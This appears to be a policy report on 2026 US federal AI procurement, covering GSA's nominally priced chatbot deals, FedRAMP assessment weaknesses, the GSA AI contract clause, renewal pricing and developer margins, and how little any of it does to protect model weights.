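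With fewer government reviewers, FedRAMP relies more on outside assessors, who are paid by the companies they assess. A former FedRAMP reviewer said that two assessors had recommended Microsoft's GCC High despite being unable to examine it fully. One denied this and the other did not comment. FedRAMP had set up a "back channel" for concerns that assessors might leave out of their official reports for fear of losing clients.

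GSA told ProPublica that the arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations. This is partly fair, since public companies also pay the accountants who audit their books. But a regulator inspects those accountants' work, and FedRAMP would need staff to inspect its auditors' work in the same way. FedRAMP's managers evidently worried about the conflict too, since they needed a back channel. GSA did not answer ProPublica's questions about the back channel.

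GSA also said that FedRAMP is meant to give agencies enough information to make their own decisions about risk. But agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review, so they may rely on the assessor's report instead.

ProPublica's evidence comes mostly from former officials and one Microsoft product, and it does not show that any AI developer passed a weak assessment. But it means an authorization is weaker proof of good security than you would expect from the number of controls.

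### How GSA's AI clause changed

On March 6, 2026, GSA published its first draft of an AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which it intended to add to Multiple Award Schedule contracts that spring. The draft would have applied to any contract for AI capabilities, banned foreign AI systems, and made the contractor responsible for the AI company's compliance. For most of the one-dollar deals, that would have made the reseller Carahsoft responsible for how OpenAI or Anthropic handled government data.

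Industry heavily criticized the draft for its scope and its ban on foreign AI, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). GSA published a narrower version on June 17. It covered only large language models that process government data and exempted those incidental to the product an agency was buying. It replaced the ban with a requirement that contractors "maximize" their use of models from American companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

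More than 75 comments followed. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule and called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it did not control. Nvidia worried instead that the duties would fall on publishers of open models who never see government data and have no contract with the government.

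The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement represents companies that sell commercial products to agencies. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), it argued that contractors can be responsible only for what they control, and that they can't guarantee a model's neutrality or stop its developer's staff from reading content. Some companies warned that they might look for government contracts outside GSA.

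GSA conceded several points. It issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, an approved departure from its standing regulation for a whole category of contracts. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, but contracting officers could use it as soon as it was issued and could add it to existing contracts, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule in a November 6 update.

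The final version excluded AI that contractors use only internally. It passed obligations down only to subcontractors that handle government data, which was close to what Nvidia had asked for. GSA also dropped most of the language on "unbiased AI principles," a phrase from a 2025 presidential order against "woke" AI, and asked instead for "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective. Tillipman's reaction was "Hallelujah," Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’*. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, still thought parts of the clause could keep companies out of the government market.

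The argument was mostly about political bias, open models and who should be responsible for someone else's AI. None of the objections Will reported were about the cost of protecting model weights, probably because GSA had not asked anyone to protect them.

### What the clause requires

Under the March draft, the government would own everything its employees put into the model and everything the model produced. The developer could not train on this data and would have to keep it separate from other customers' data. The developer's staff could look at it only when strictly necessary, and the system would have to record each time they did in a log the government could see. When the contract ended, the developer would have to delete the data and certify in writing that it had done so.

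The draft required the company to notify the government of a security incident within 72 hours and to send daily updates until it had resolved the problem. The company also had to keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days. The draft's definition of an incident came from a federal cybersecurity law that covers threats to information and information systems in general. A developer might therefore have had to report the theft of model weights from the system serving an agency, even if the thief ignored the agency's files.

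The final clause also has a 72-hour deadline, but it is for telling the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause itself, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A theft of weights alone would not clearly count as a material violation. Developers also have seven days to report changes that make a model more biased, weaken its safety guardrails or make it perform worse. Copying a model does not change it, so a theft would not trigger that requirement.

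The final clause lets companies that provide hosting, support, security and maintenance see government data only as far as their work on the contract requires. It also protects what GSA calls "government usage context," meaning records from the government's use of the AI that reveal how the government works. For example, a log of investigators' prompts could reveal what they were investigating. The government may run automated tests of the model for safety and bias, but these examine the model's answers and would not find a poorly secured server.

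GSA's title reflects this focus on data, having changed from safeguarding "Artificial Intelligence Systems" in the March draft to safeguarding data within them in the June draft. The law firm Venable (2026) thought the change might be little more than branding, because many provisions still gave the government a lot of control over the system. But control over how a model behaves for an agency does not stop anyone from copying the model.

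The March draft mentions model weights only once, in a provision that a model must not refuse government requests because of its maker's discretionary policies. GSA added that this did not require a company to change the weights. The final clause defines an "open-weight model" as one whose weights are public, to set rules on foreign control. None of the requirements that Will or Wiley described obliges a developer to keep its weights secret. Such a requirement would be odd, since agencies can also buy models that anyone may download.

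The March draft came close to protecting weights in one case. If a developer customized a model for an agency, it would have had to treat the customized version as the government's confidential information and delete it when the contract ended. Customizing often means giving a finished model some extra training, which leaves most of what it already learned intact, so the protected version would have been nearly as valuable as the original. But the one-dollar subscriptions were for the standard product, so this requirement would not have covered them.

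### How much of this protects model weights

Supporters of security conditions can still argue that defenses built for an agency's data also help protect the weights. The weights must be on the same machines that process the agency's prompts, so intrusion detection for the data also gives the weights some protection. The table applies this argument to typical controls for a government cloud service.

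| Control | Weights in the government service | Weights on the developer's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Strict logins and staff permissions | Protected | Protected if the company uses the same login system there |
| Monitoring of outgoing traffic | Protected if it catches very large transfers | Protected only if the monitoring covers those networks |
| Prompt repair of software flaws | Protected | Protected where the same software runs |
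| Encryption of stored files | Partly protected, since computers usually decrypt weights to run a model | Not protected unless the company encrypts them there too |
| Separation of customers' data | Not protected | Not protected |
| Limits on staff reading prompts | Not protected | Not protected |
| Deletion of data when the contract ends | Not protected | Not protected |

The most useful controls for protecting model weights come from FedRAMP, while GSA's AI clause mostly protects the customer's data. But FedRAMP's controls apply only inside the provider's authorization boundary, which normally excludes the training machines that hold the newest weights.

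Security improvements spread beyond the authorization boundary mainly when a company finds it easier to apply them everywhere. Running two login systems is a nuisance, and an engineer who has learned to build a secure government service may apply the same habits elsewhere. A small company with few defenses could gain a lot this way. For a large company with a security department, authorization may mostly mean documenting what it already does.

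The benefit also depends on who operates the machines. When agencies use Claude through Amazon's or Google's government clouds, the cloud company does much of the work to meet the controls, and that work doesn't make Anthropic's own machines safer.

A separate set of GSA rules covers contractors' own computers. Simon, in *New GSA guide imposes strict cybersecurity obligations on government contractors*, explained that contractors must apply a NIST security standard to systems that hold the government's unclassified information. According to Mondaq's *Surprise GSA releases new cybersecurity requirements*, an independent assessor must examine these systems, and GSA wants quarterly vulnerability scan reports. The rules are not specific to AI, and a developer can avoid applying them to its training machines by keeping government information off them. This separation is sensible for protecting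 the government's data, but it doesn't make the model weights any more secure.

Compliance could even draw effort away from protecting the model weights. Experienced security engineers are scarce, and if the company assigns them to prepare FedRAMP evidence for six months, they can't spend that time restricting access to the training machines. The hypothetical $500,000 of extra protection at the start of this section depends on the company hiring new people for the government work. If it reassigned people who had been guarding the weights, the gain could be zero or negative.

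Even if a developer added staff, the cheap deals should get credit only for work it would not have done without them. Microsoft had High authorization for its main clouds before it gave Copilot away, and Claude was ready for sensitive work before Anthropic cut its price to a dollar. The case for crediting the deals is stronger for ChatGPT and Gemini, which got their authorizations during the promotional period, but the prospect of paid sales might have been enough to prompt that work.

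### Leverage at a price of one dollar

An agency that pays a dollar cannot threaten to take its money elsewhere the way a customer who pays a lot can. If the agency of 10,000 users in the earlier calculation had canceled, the developer would have saved between $0.7 million and $2.5 million a year in serving costs. Exercising the right in the final clause to suspend use of a model "at any time" would hurt the developer's reputation and later sales, but it would cut its computing bill in the short run.

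The clause's financial penalty shrinks with the price as well. If the government ends a contract because the contractor broke the rules, the contractor may owe the cost of removing the AI from agency systems, but GSA capped this at 25% of the value of the affected order. For an agency that bought Gemini at the current price, the most it could recover is:

0.25 × $0.47 = about 12 cents

Other laws, such as the False Claims Act, have larger penalties. A company that lies about its security to get paid can be sued under the Act for triple damages and a fine of more than $10,000 for each false claim. But damages are usually based on what the government paid or lost, and it paid less than a dollar.

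GSA's main leverage was over future business. A developer that had lost money on its first year of federal sales would not want GSA to shut it out just as agencies started to pay. That risk probably explains why OpenAI and Google sought authorization. This leverage works only for conditions that cost less than the developer hopes to earn. Data terms like those in GSA's clause are cheap for a company that already offers them to business customers, but protecting weights against the most capable spies could take years and cost far more than early federal sales were likely to bring in.

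GSA also had reasons not to press developers hard on security. It wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly and was announcing a new deal every few weeks, so delaying one until the developer had secured its training machines would have worked against that goal. The softening of the AI clause suggests that GSA took the risk of losing developers seriously.

### The removal and return of Claude

GSA removed Anthropic, one of the one-dollar sellers, from the Multiple Award Schedule on February 27, 2026, the same day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that the order followed a Pentagon demand earlier that year to use Claude for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic had refused to give up its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

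The government also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can keep a company's products out of defense work. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) linked the first draft of the AI clause to this dispute. GSA published that draft a week after the removal. One provision would have required AI companies to let the government use their products for "any lawful Government purpose."

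Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's order. GSA had taken Claude back by October 27 at the latest, when Wilkinson reported that the agency had expanded an Anthropic deal it had already extended once. GSA had probably restored Claude by August 10, because the original offer was due to end that day and the agency extended it.

The government was able to remove a cheap product within hours, but doing so achieved little by itself, since the one-dollar sales brought Anthropic almost no revenue. Anthropic had much more to lose from the rest of the dispute, including a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and sales to defense contractors that might have to stop using Claude. It still went to court instead of accepting the Pentagon's terms.

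Anthropic might have resisted a security condition less than it resisted the Pentagon's demand. It objected to that demand on principle, but it already wanted to keep its weights from being stolen and would have argued mainly about cost and speed. But the government used its power as a buyer to change what Claude could be used for. As far as anyone has reported, it did not make better protection of the weights a condition of Claude's return.

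### The White House commitments

The government has since obtained security-related promises without buying anything. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. On December 3 the White House said six of them would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

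The companies are to hire the auditors themselves, apparently without federal money. ProPublica criticized FedRAMP for the same arrangement, in which the company under examination pays the examiner. Nvidia, mainly a chip maker, had no one-dollar chatbot to sell, so the administration evidently had ways to get a company's agreement other than offering to buy its AI.

An outside audit could protect model weights better than FedRAMP does if it covers the whole company, including the machines researchers use to train new models. The companies face a deadline of January 31, 2027, for minimum standards on internal controls. If those standards restrict who can copy the weights, GSA could make them a condition of selling to agencies, as Tillipman has suggested the government could do with other voluntary rules. Developers would then have to meet them, probably at their own expense, to keep their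 federal customers.

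## Expiry, renewal and the return to paid use in 2026

If the one-dollar deals were loss leaders, the developers should have begun to recover their money when the deals expired in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic did start charging agencies per token that fall, at discounts of 50% and 40% respectively. Google kept its price at 47 cents per agency.

### The warning before renewal

Jessica Tillipman published an analysis of the promotional prices in March 2026, when agencies still had about half a year to prepare. It relied on the theory of switching costs, meaning everything a customer loses by changing supplier. Suppose a rival tool costs $1 million a year, and moving to it would cost an agency $300,000 in retraining and lost work. The current supplier can then charge almost $1.3 million for the coming year before the agency saves money by leaving. (These figures are invented.)

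Tillipman thought habit, rather than any technical tie to one chatbot, made the deals hard to leave. Employees fit the tool into their work, offices reorganize around it, and the agency gradually loses the people and skills it would need to manage without it. Leaving then means "unwinding months of institutional dependency," according to a passage of the paper quoted by FedScoop. At a webinar in August, Tillipman said "I would weep" about having to destroy a Claude account full of projects.

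An agency has the most bargaining power before anyone has used the tool. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," Tillipman wrote. At the start, the agency can easily turn the offer down and the developer is eager to win a customer, so it is easy to get a promise about later prices or help with moving data out. A year later, the developer knows how much trouble a cancellation would cause the agency.

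Canceling a subscription may not stop employees from using AI. FedScoop cited a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organization had not approved. If an agency cancels to save money, its documents could end up in employees' personal AI accounts.

Agencies had little information for budgeting a second year. Gemini's renewal had no price. The reseller Carahsoft indicated that ChatGPT's price would be tiered by number of users, but OpenAI ended up charging by the token. For Claude, Carahsoft gave only the date when access would end.

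Tillipman wanted agencies to get a binding price for after the promotion, and the right to leave on workable terms, before accepting an offer. They should also set limits on their pilots and track how dependent they are becoming. GSA should require every OneGov company to publish its terms for the whole life of the product in a uniform way.

A binding price for later use would have protected agencies best, but a developer in August 2025 could hardly have known what its models would cost to run in 2027. It might have quoted a high price to be safe, or refused to quote one. Market prices have also fallen since. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. An agency with a fixed price from 2025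 could have paid more than the market price. A price cap would have avoided that by letting the agency pay the market price if it was lower.

### GSA's reply and the evidence on use

Laura Stanton, then the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said in the agency's September announcement of the new OpenAI agreement that agencies had wanted to "try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition." She said paying for use was the next logical step now that AI was part of their regular work. In August, Geoffrey Sage of NASA's procurement office had said that OneGov was "tremendous in order to really prove value," according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026).

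At the same event, Anil Chaudhry, the Transportation Department's senior AI advisor, encouraged employees to take "an educated risk that we can walk back." Tillipman would agree that there is a risk but doubts that agencies can reverse course so easily. A trial is a good reason to start with a low price, but it doesn't explain why agencies should start without knowing what they will pay afterward.

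Stanton argued more convincingly that the government loses bargaining power when its agencies negotiate separately. One office whose staff have come to rely on ChatGPT is in a weak position, but GSA negotiates for the whole government and can point to several competing products.

Agencies used the tools. The departments of Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs and State had adopted AI through OneGov, according to Potomac Officers Club, an events organizer for government contractors. Anthropic counted about 500 federal, state and local organizations using Claude in *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). It also reported that Claude usage across federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year, and that weekly active users of Claude for Government had grown about eightfold since February.

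Anthropic gave no totals, but these growth rates probably start from small numbers. A year earlier, the $1 offer was only about two months old, and Claude for Government did not become generally available until September 30, 2026. Usage can also grow much faster than the number of users if some of them start running coding agents.

OpenAI's figure is also hard to interpret. In August, its spokesperson counted 1 million "users." A month later, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) reported that more than 1 million government employees "have access" to ChatGPT, but employees with access may not use it.

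The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, tries to reduce the risk of lock-in by letting its employees choose between ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and Claude. More than 70% of them use at least one, according to *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026). Adam Starr, the chief information officer, wants to keep several tools so that "vendors can compete for our business every day."

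Enthusiasm for the tools varied widely within OPM. A June survey measured how willing employees were to recommend them, on a scale from −100 to 100. The overall score was 17.9, but the director's office scored 95.7 and the human capital office 64.1, so some other offices must have scored well below 17.9. Staff in those offices would presumably miss the tools less.

OPM's approach makes it easier to leave any one supplier, though not to give up AI. If ChatGPT becomes too expensive, employees who already use Claude can move their work there without much training. But if every developer raises its prices, having four tools doesn't help. Agencies' long-run costs therefore depend on whether the developers keep competing.

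### The agreements that replaced the nominal prices

OpenAI was the first to replace its one-dollar offer. OpenAI and GSA announced the new terms on September 10, 2026. The old deal ended on September 30, and the new one runs from October 1, 2026, to December 31, 2028. Agencies get 50% off the price of tokens across the ChatGPT models, including FedRAMP-authorized versions, and don't have to commit to a minimum order.

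OpenAI also waived its license fee, normally $15 per user per month:

$15 × 12 = $180 per user per year

That is almost as much as the $191 a year that ChatGPT Enterprise cost agencies before the one-dollar offer. But the old subscription included ordinary use, which agencies now pay for separately. An agency can give everyone a free account and pay only when people use it.

Under the agreement, state, local and tribal governments can get the same terms as federal agencies, which OpenAI said made about 23 million public employees eligible. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reported that governments can order from OpenAI directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces. OpenAI's *A new offer for US government organizations* limits the discount to "eligible first-party usage," so an agency that uses OpenAI's models inside another company's software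 may not qualify. Each agency has to place and fund its own order.

Anthropic took longer to settle on new terms. It had already extended its $1 offer from August 10 to September 30, and in mid-September it extended the offer again, to October 31 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). On October 27 it announced a 40% discount on Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the API, which lets programmers build Claude into their own software. This agreement also has no minimum spend and is open to state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Agencies that buy Claude through a cloud provider are due to get the discount in the following months.

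Google has changed only the end date of its 47-cent Gemini offer, extending it first from September 30 to November 15 and then to February 28, 2027. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA posted the second extension on November 17, two days after the offer had expired. The package also includes 20% off the list price of Google's own cloud services. Google declined to comment on its plans.

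The xAI and Perplexity offers had not yet ended, and an agency that joined Microsoft's Copilot offer just before the sign-up deadline could still be in its free year. The table shows the terms at the start of December 2026.

| Product | Price for agencies | End date |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% off tokens, no license fee | December 31, 2028 |
| Claude | 40% off | Not given in Anthropic's announcement |
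| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | February 28, 2027 |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | About May 2027 |
| Copilot | Free for an agency's first 12 months, then 50% off, then 25% off | Free use ends by about September 2027 |

An agency could therefore still get a capable chatbot for less than a dollar, though it might have to switch products. GSA's own AI platform for agencies, USAi, also stopped being free in 2026, as Will reported.

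The timing of the announcements supports Tillipman's worry about bargaining power. Agencies had 20 days' notice of OpenAI's new prices and four days' notice of Anthropic's. Few agencies could run a competition or move thousands of employees to another tool in that time. The short notice did less harm because there was no minimum purchase, so an agency could accept the new terms and leave later.

### What an agency now pays

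Paying by the token makes the bill depend on which model employees choose and how much they give it to read. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, lists the commercial prices of three Claude models. Consider the agency with 10,000 employees again, and suppose that 3,000 of them use Claude. Each gives it 2 million tokens to read every month and gets 200,000 tokens back. (These amounts are invented.)

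| Model | List price per million tokens read | List price per million tokens written | Agency's annual bill at 40% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $129,600 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $259,200 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $648,000 |

For Opus 5.5, for example, the monthly list price per user is:

2 × $4 + 0.2 × $20 = $12

The discount brings this down to $7.20 per user per month, or $259,200 for 3,000 users over 12 months. The calculation leaves out any per-account fee, which Anthropic charges commercial Claude Enterprise customers, and the lower rates for text the model has already processed.

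Now add 50 programmers who run agents on Opus 5.5 all day and each use 100 times as many tokens as an ordinary employee:

50 × 12 × 100 × $7.20 = $432,000

Fifty people then cost the agency more than the other 3,000 combined. Wilkinson reports that the research firm Gartner has warned that such bills are hard to predict, partly because vendors are not open about how they count tokens. OpenAI promised agencies usage estimates and spending controls, which should help, but an agency that sets a strict limit may have to cut off its heaviest users before the end of the year.

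OpenAI's terms, which GSA described as more than two years of "stable, discounted pricing," fix the discount at half the list price but don't fix the list price itself. Agencies will pay more if OpenAI raises its list price or if they move to a newer, more expensive model, and less if list prices fall.

### What the developers could earn

Anthropic estimated that its discounts would save "the government" $1 billion. If that is 40% of the list price, the amount of use it expects is:

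$1 billion ÷ 0.40 = $2.5 billion at list price

$2.5 billion − $1 billion = $1.5 billion paid

Anthropic did not say what period this $1.5 billion estimate covers, or whether it includes the state and local governments that can also use the discount. The company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the estimate equals about 2.2% of annual revenue if it covers one year. If it covers 27 months, the length of OpenAI's agreement, it comes to about $667 million a year, or about 1% of revenue.

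Either way, the estimate assumes a lot of use, which no agency has promised to pay for. $1.5 billion is about $430 for each of the 3.5 million federal employees whom GSA counts as having access to some AI tool, and many of them work at agencies that chose a competitor. In the example above, an ordinary user of Opus 5.5 costs the agency $86 a year. Anthropic must be expecting many heavy users, a long period, a lot of business from states and cities, or some combination.

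How much the developer keeps depends on its serving cost. For each dollar of use at list price:

amount kept = $1 − discount − serving cost

For each dollar of list price, if serving costs 40 cents, the developer keeps 10 cents at a 50% discount and 20 cents at a 40% discount. If serving costs 55 cents, the developer loses 5 cents at a 50% discount and keeps 5 cents at a 40% discount.

Anthropic's filings for its stock offering help improve these assumptions. According to Sacra, the company spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue, up from 48% in the second. These totals include more than the cost of answering customers. PitchBook (2026), which analyzes private companies for investors, estimated Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter at about 44%, implying that delivering the product cost about 56% of revenue.

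| Serving cost per dollar of use at list price | Basis | Kept at 50% off | Kept at 40% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | Assumption | 10 cents | 20 cents |
| 48 cents | Anthropic's total computing, second quarter | 2 cents | 12 cents |
| 56 cents | PitchBook's estimate, second quarter | −6 cents | 4 cents |
| 58 cents | Anthropic's total computing, third quarter | −8 cents | 2 cents |

PitchBook's figure looks too high to be computing alone. All of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs came to 48% of revenue in the same quarter, so the other 8% of revenue would have to be something else, such as customer support.

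These percentages are also shares of what customers paid, and some customers had their own discounts. If they paid 90% of the list price on average, a cost of 48% of revenue would be 43% of list price. That would leave Anthropic 17 cents at its government discount.

However, serving new customers may cost more than average. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments and $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. The short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing bought under multi-year contracts, and it made up about half of all computing spending that quarter. If growing use by agencies forces Anthropic to rent more machines at short notice, it could lose money on the extra tokens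 even while it profits on the average one.

The 50% column applies to OpenAI only if its costs resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to a financial statement reported by the journalist Ed Zitron and discussed in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Those costs include research and training, so they don't show what it costs to serve one more agency. OpenAI can afford the larger discount if its models cost less to run, relative to the price it charges, than Anthropic's do.

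Anthropic probably earns something on its discounted sales, while OpenAI may be closer to breaking even. Resellers and cloud companies take a share of these small margins, and the cost of meeting federal requirements reduces them further.

Anthropic makes $100 million on the $2.5 billion of use at list price if its margin is 4 cents on the dollar, and $500 million if its margin is 20 cents. If it spends 2% of that on security, as in the earlier illustrations, the spending comes to between $2 million and $10 million over the whole period. The company owes suppliers $69.8 billion in the 12 months from September 30, 2026, almost all of it for computing.

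### How the prediction has fared

The basic prediction was correct. Two of the main developers gave their products away, waited until they had more than a hundred orders, and then began to charge. The agency in the example went from paying a dollar to paying between $130,000 and $650,000, or over $1 million if it also has the 50 programmers and everyone else uses Fable 5.1.

There is little sign so far that the developers are exploiting their position. A supplier would have no reason to offer half price with no minimum order if it knew its customers could not leave. Federal agencies also pay less than ordinary commercial customers, which does not look much like buying-in. Microsoft's free security upgrade, by contrast, led agencies to a more expensive license than their old one.

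Google's extension is probably the best protection agencies have against higher prices. As long as Gemini costs 47 cents, OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade agencies that their own tools are worth paying more for. This protection is temporary and depends on Google's willingness to keep losing money, but it has already continued two months past the end of the original offer.

The discounts could instead be a longer version of the same strategy. OpenAI's free accounts make it easy to give every public employee in the country access to ChatGPT, and the company's revenue grows whenever they use it more, without anyone having to approve a new price. If so, the time to test the prediction is January 2029, after OpenAI's discount has ended and agencies have had more than three years to get used to the product.

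The developers are still far from recovering what they lost. If serving cost is 48% of list price and use stays the same, Anthropic needs four years of sales at its new price to make up for one year at a dollar. OpenAI, with the same costs, would need 24 years. A company that expected to recover its losses quickly would not have chosen these discounts unless it expected computing to become much cheaper or agencies' use to grow greatly.

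GSA was late in adopting some of Tillipman's safeguards. OpenAI has published a discount and an end date, and agencies can leave at any time. OpenAI's reports to GSA on agencies' use should also make dependence easier to track. But nobody has published a price for ChatGPT after 2028 or for Gemini after February 2027, so an agency that signs up for the 47-cent offer today doesn't know what it will pay later, just like agencies that signed up in 2025.

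Agencies' spending in fiscal 2027 will be the first real evidence on lock-in. If they pay a lot for ChatGPT while Gemini is almost free, either they find ChatGPT much better or switching is too much trouble. OPM and other agencies with several tools could help show which is true, because their employees can change products without a new procurement. If employees there switch often while those at agencies with a single tool keep using it, the lack of an alternative is a better explanation than habit.

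### Security in the new agreements

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic announced any payment for its own security under the new agreements, and Google's extension kept the old price.

The security provisions that OpenAI did announce help its customers. It still subsidizes their security while charging them for tokens. Any government body whose identity OpenAI has verified can use Daybreak Blue, a service for cyber defenders, at half the commercial price. Daybreak Red, a more powerful version for advanced research on software flaws, is available on request at full price. A week earlier, OpenAI had committed $1 billion worldwide to subsidized access, training and support for defenders of critical systems.

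Anthropic's announcement is likewise about protecting government work. The company is seeking FedRAMP Moderate authorization for Claude Enterprise. It also described how a federal security team used Anthropic's Mythos model to find and fix a flaw in about two days, after human testers had missed it the month before. These are good reasons for an agency to buy Claude, but neither provides money to protect the model's weights.

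Paid use gives the government revenue it can withhold, which it lacked when the deals cost a dollar. If Anthropic expects to keep between $100 million and $500 million from its government sales, GSA could ask for security measures that cost a fraction of that and still leave the company better off. GSA would have to write those measures into the agreements, but the published terms of the two new agreements contain only conditions on government data.

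Anthropic warned investors in its amended filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up progress, Rijo reported. Meeting the threshold would trigger extra safety rules. If those rules require better protection for the model weights, Anthropic will have to pay for it whether or not agencies buy any tokens.
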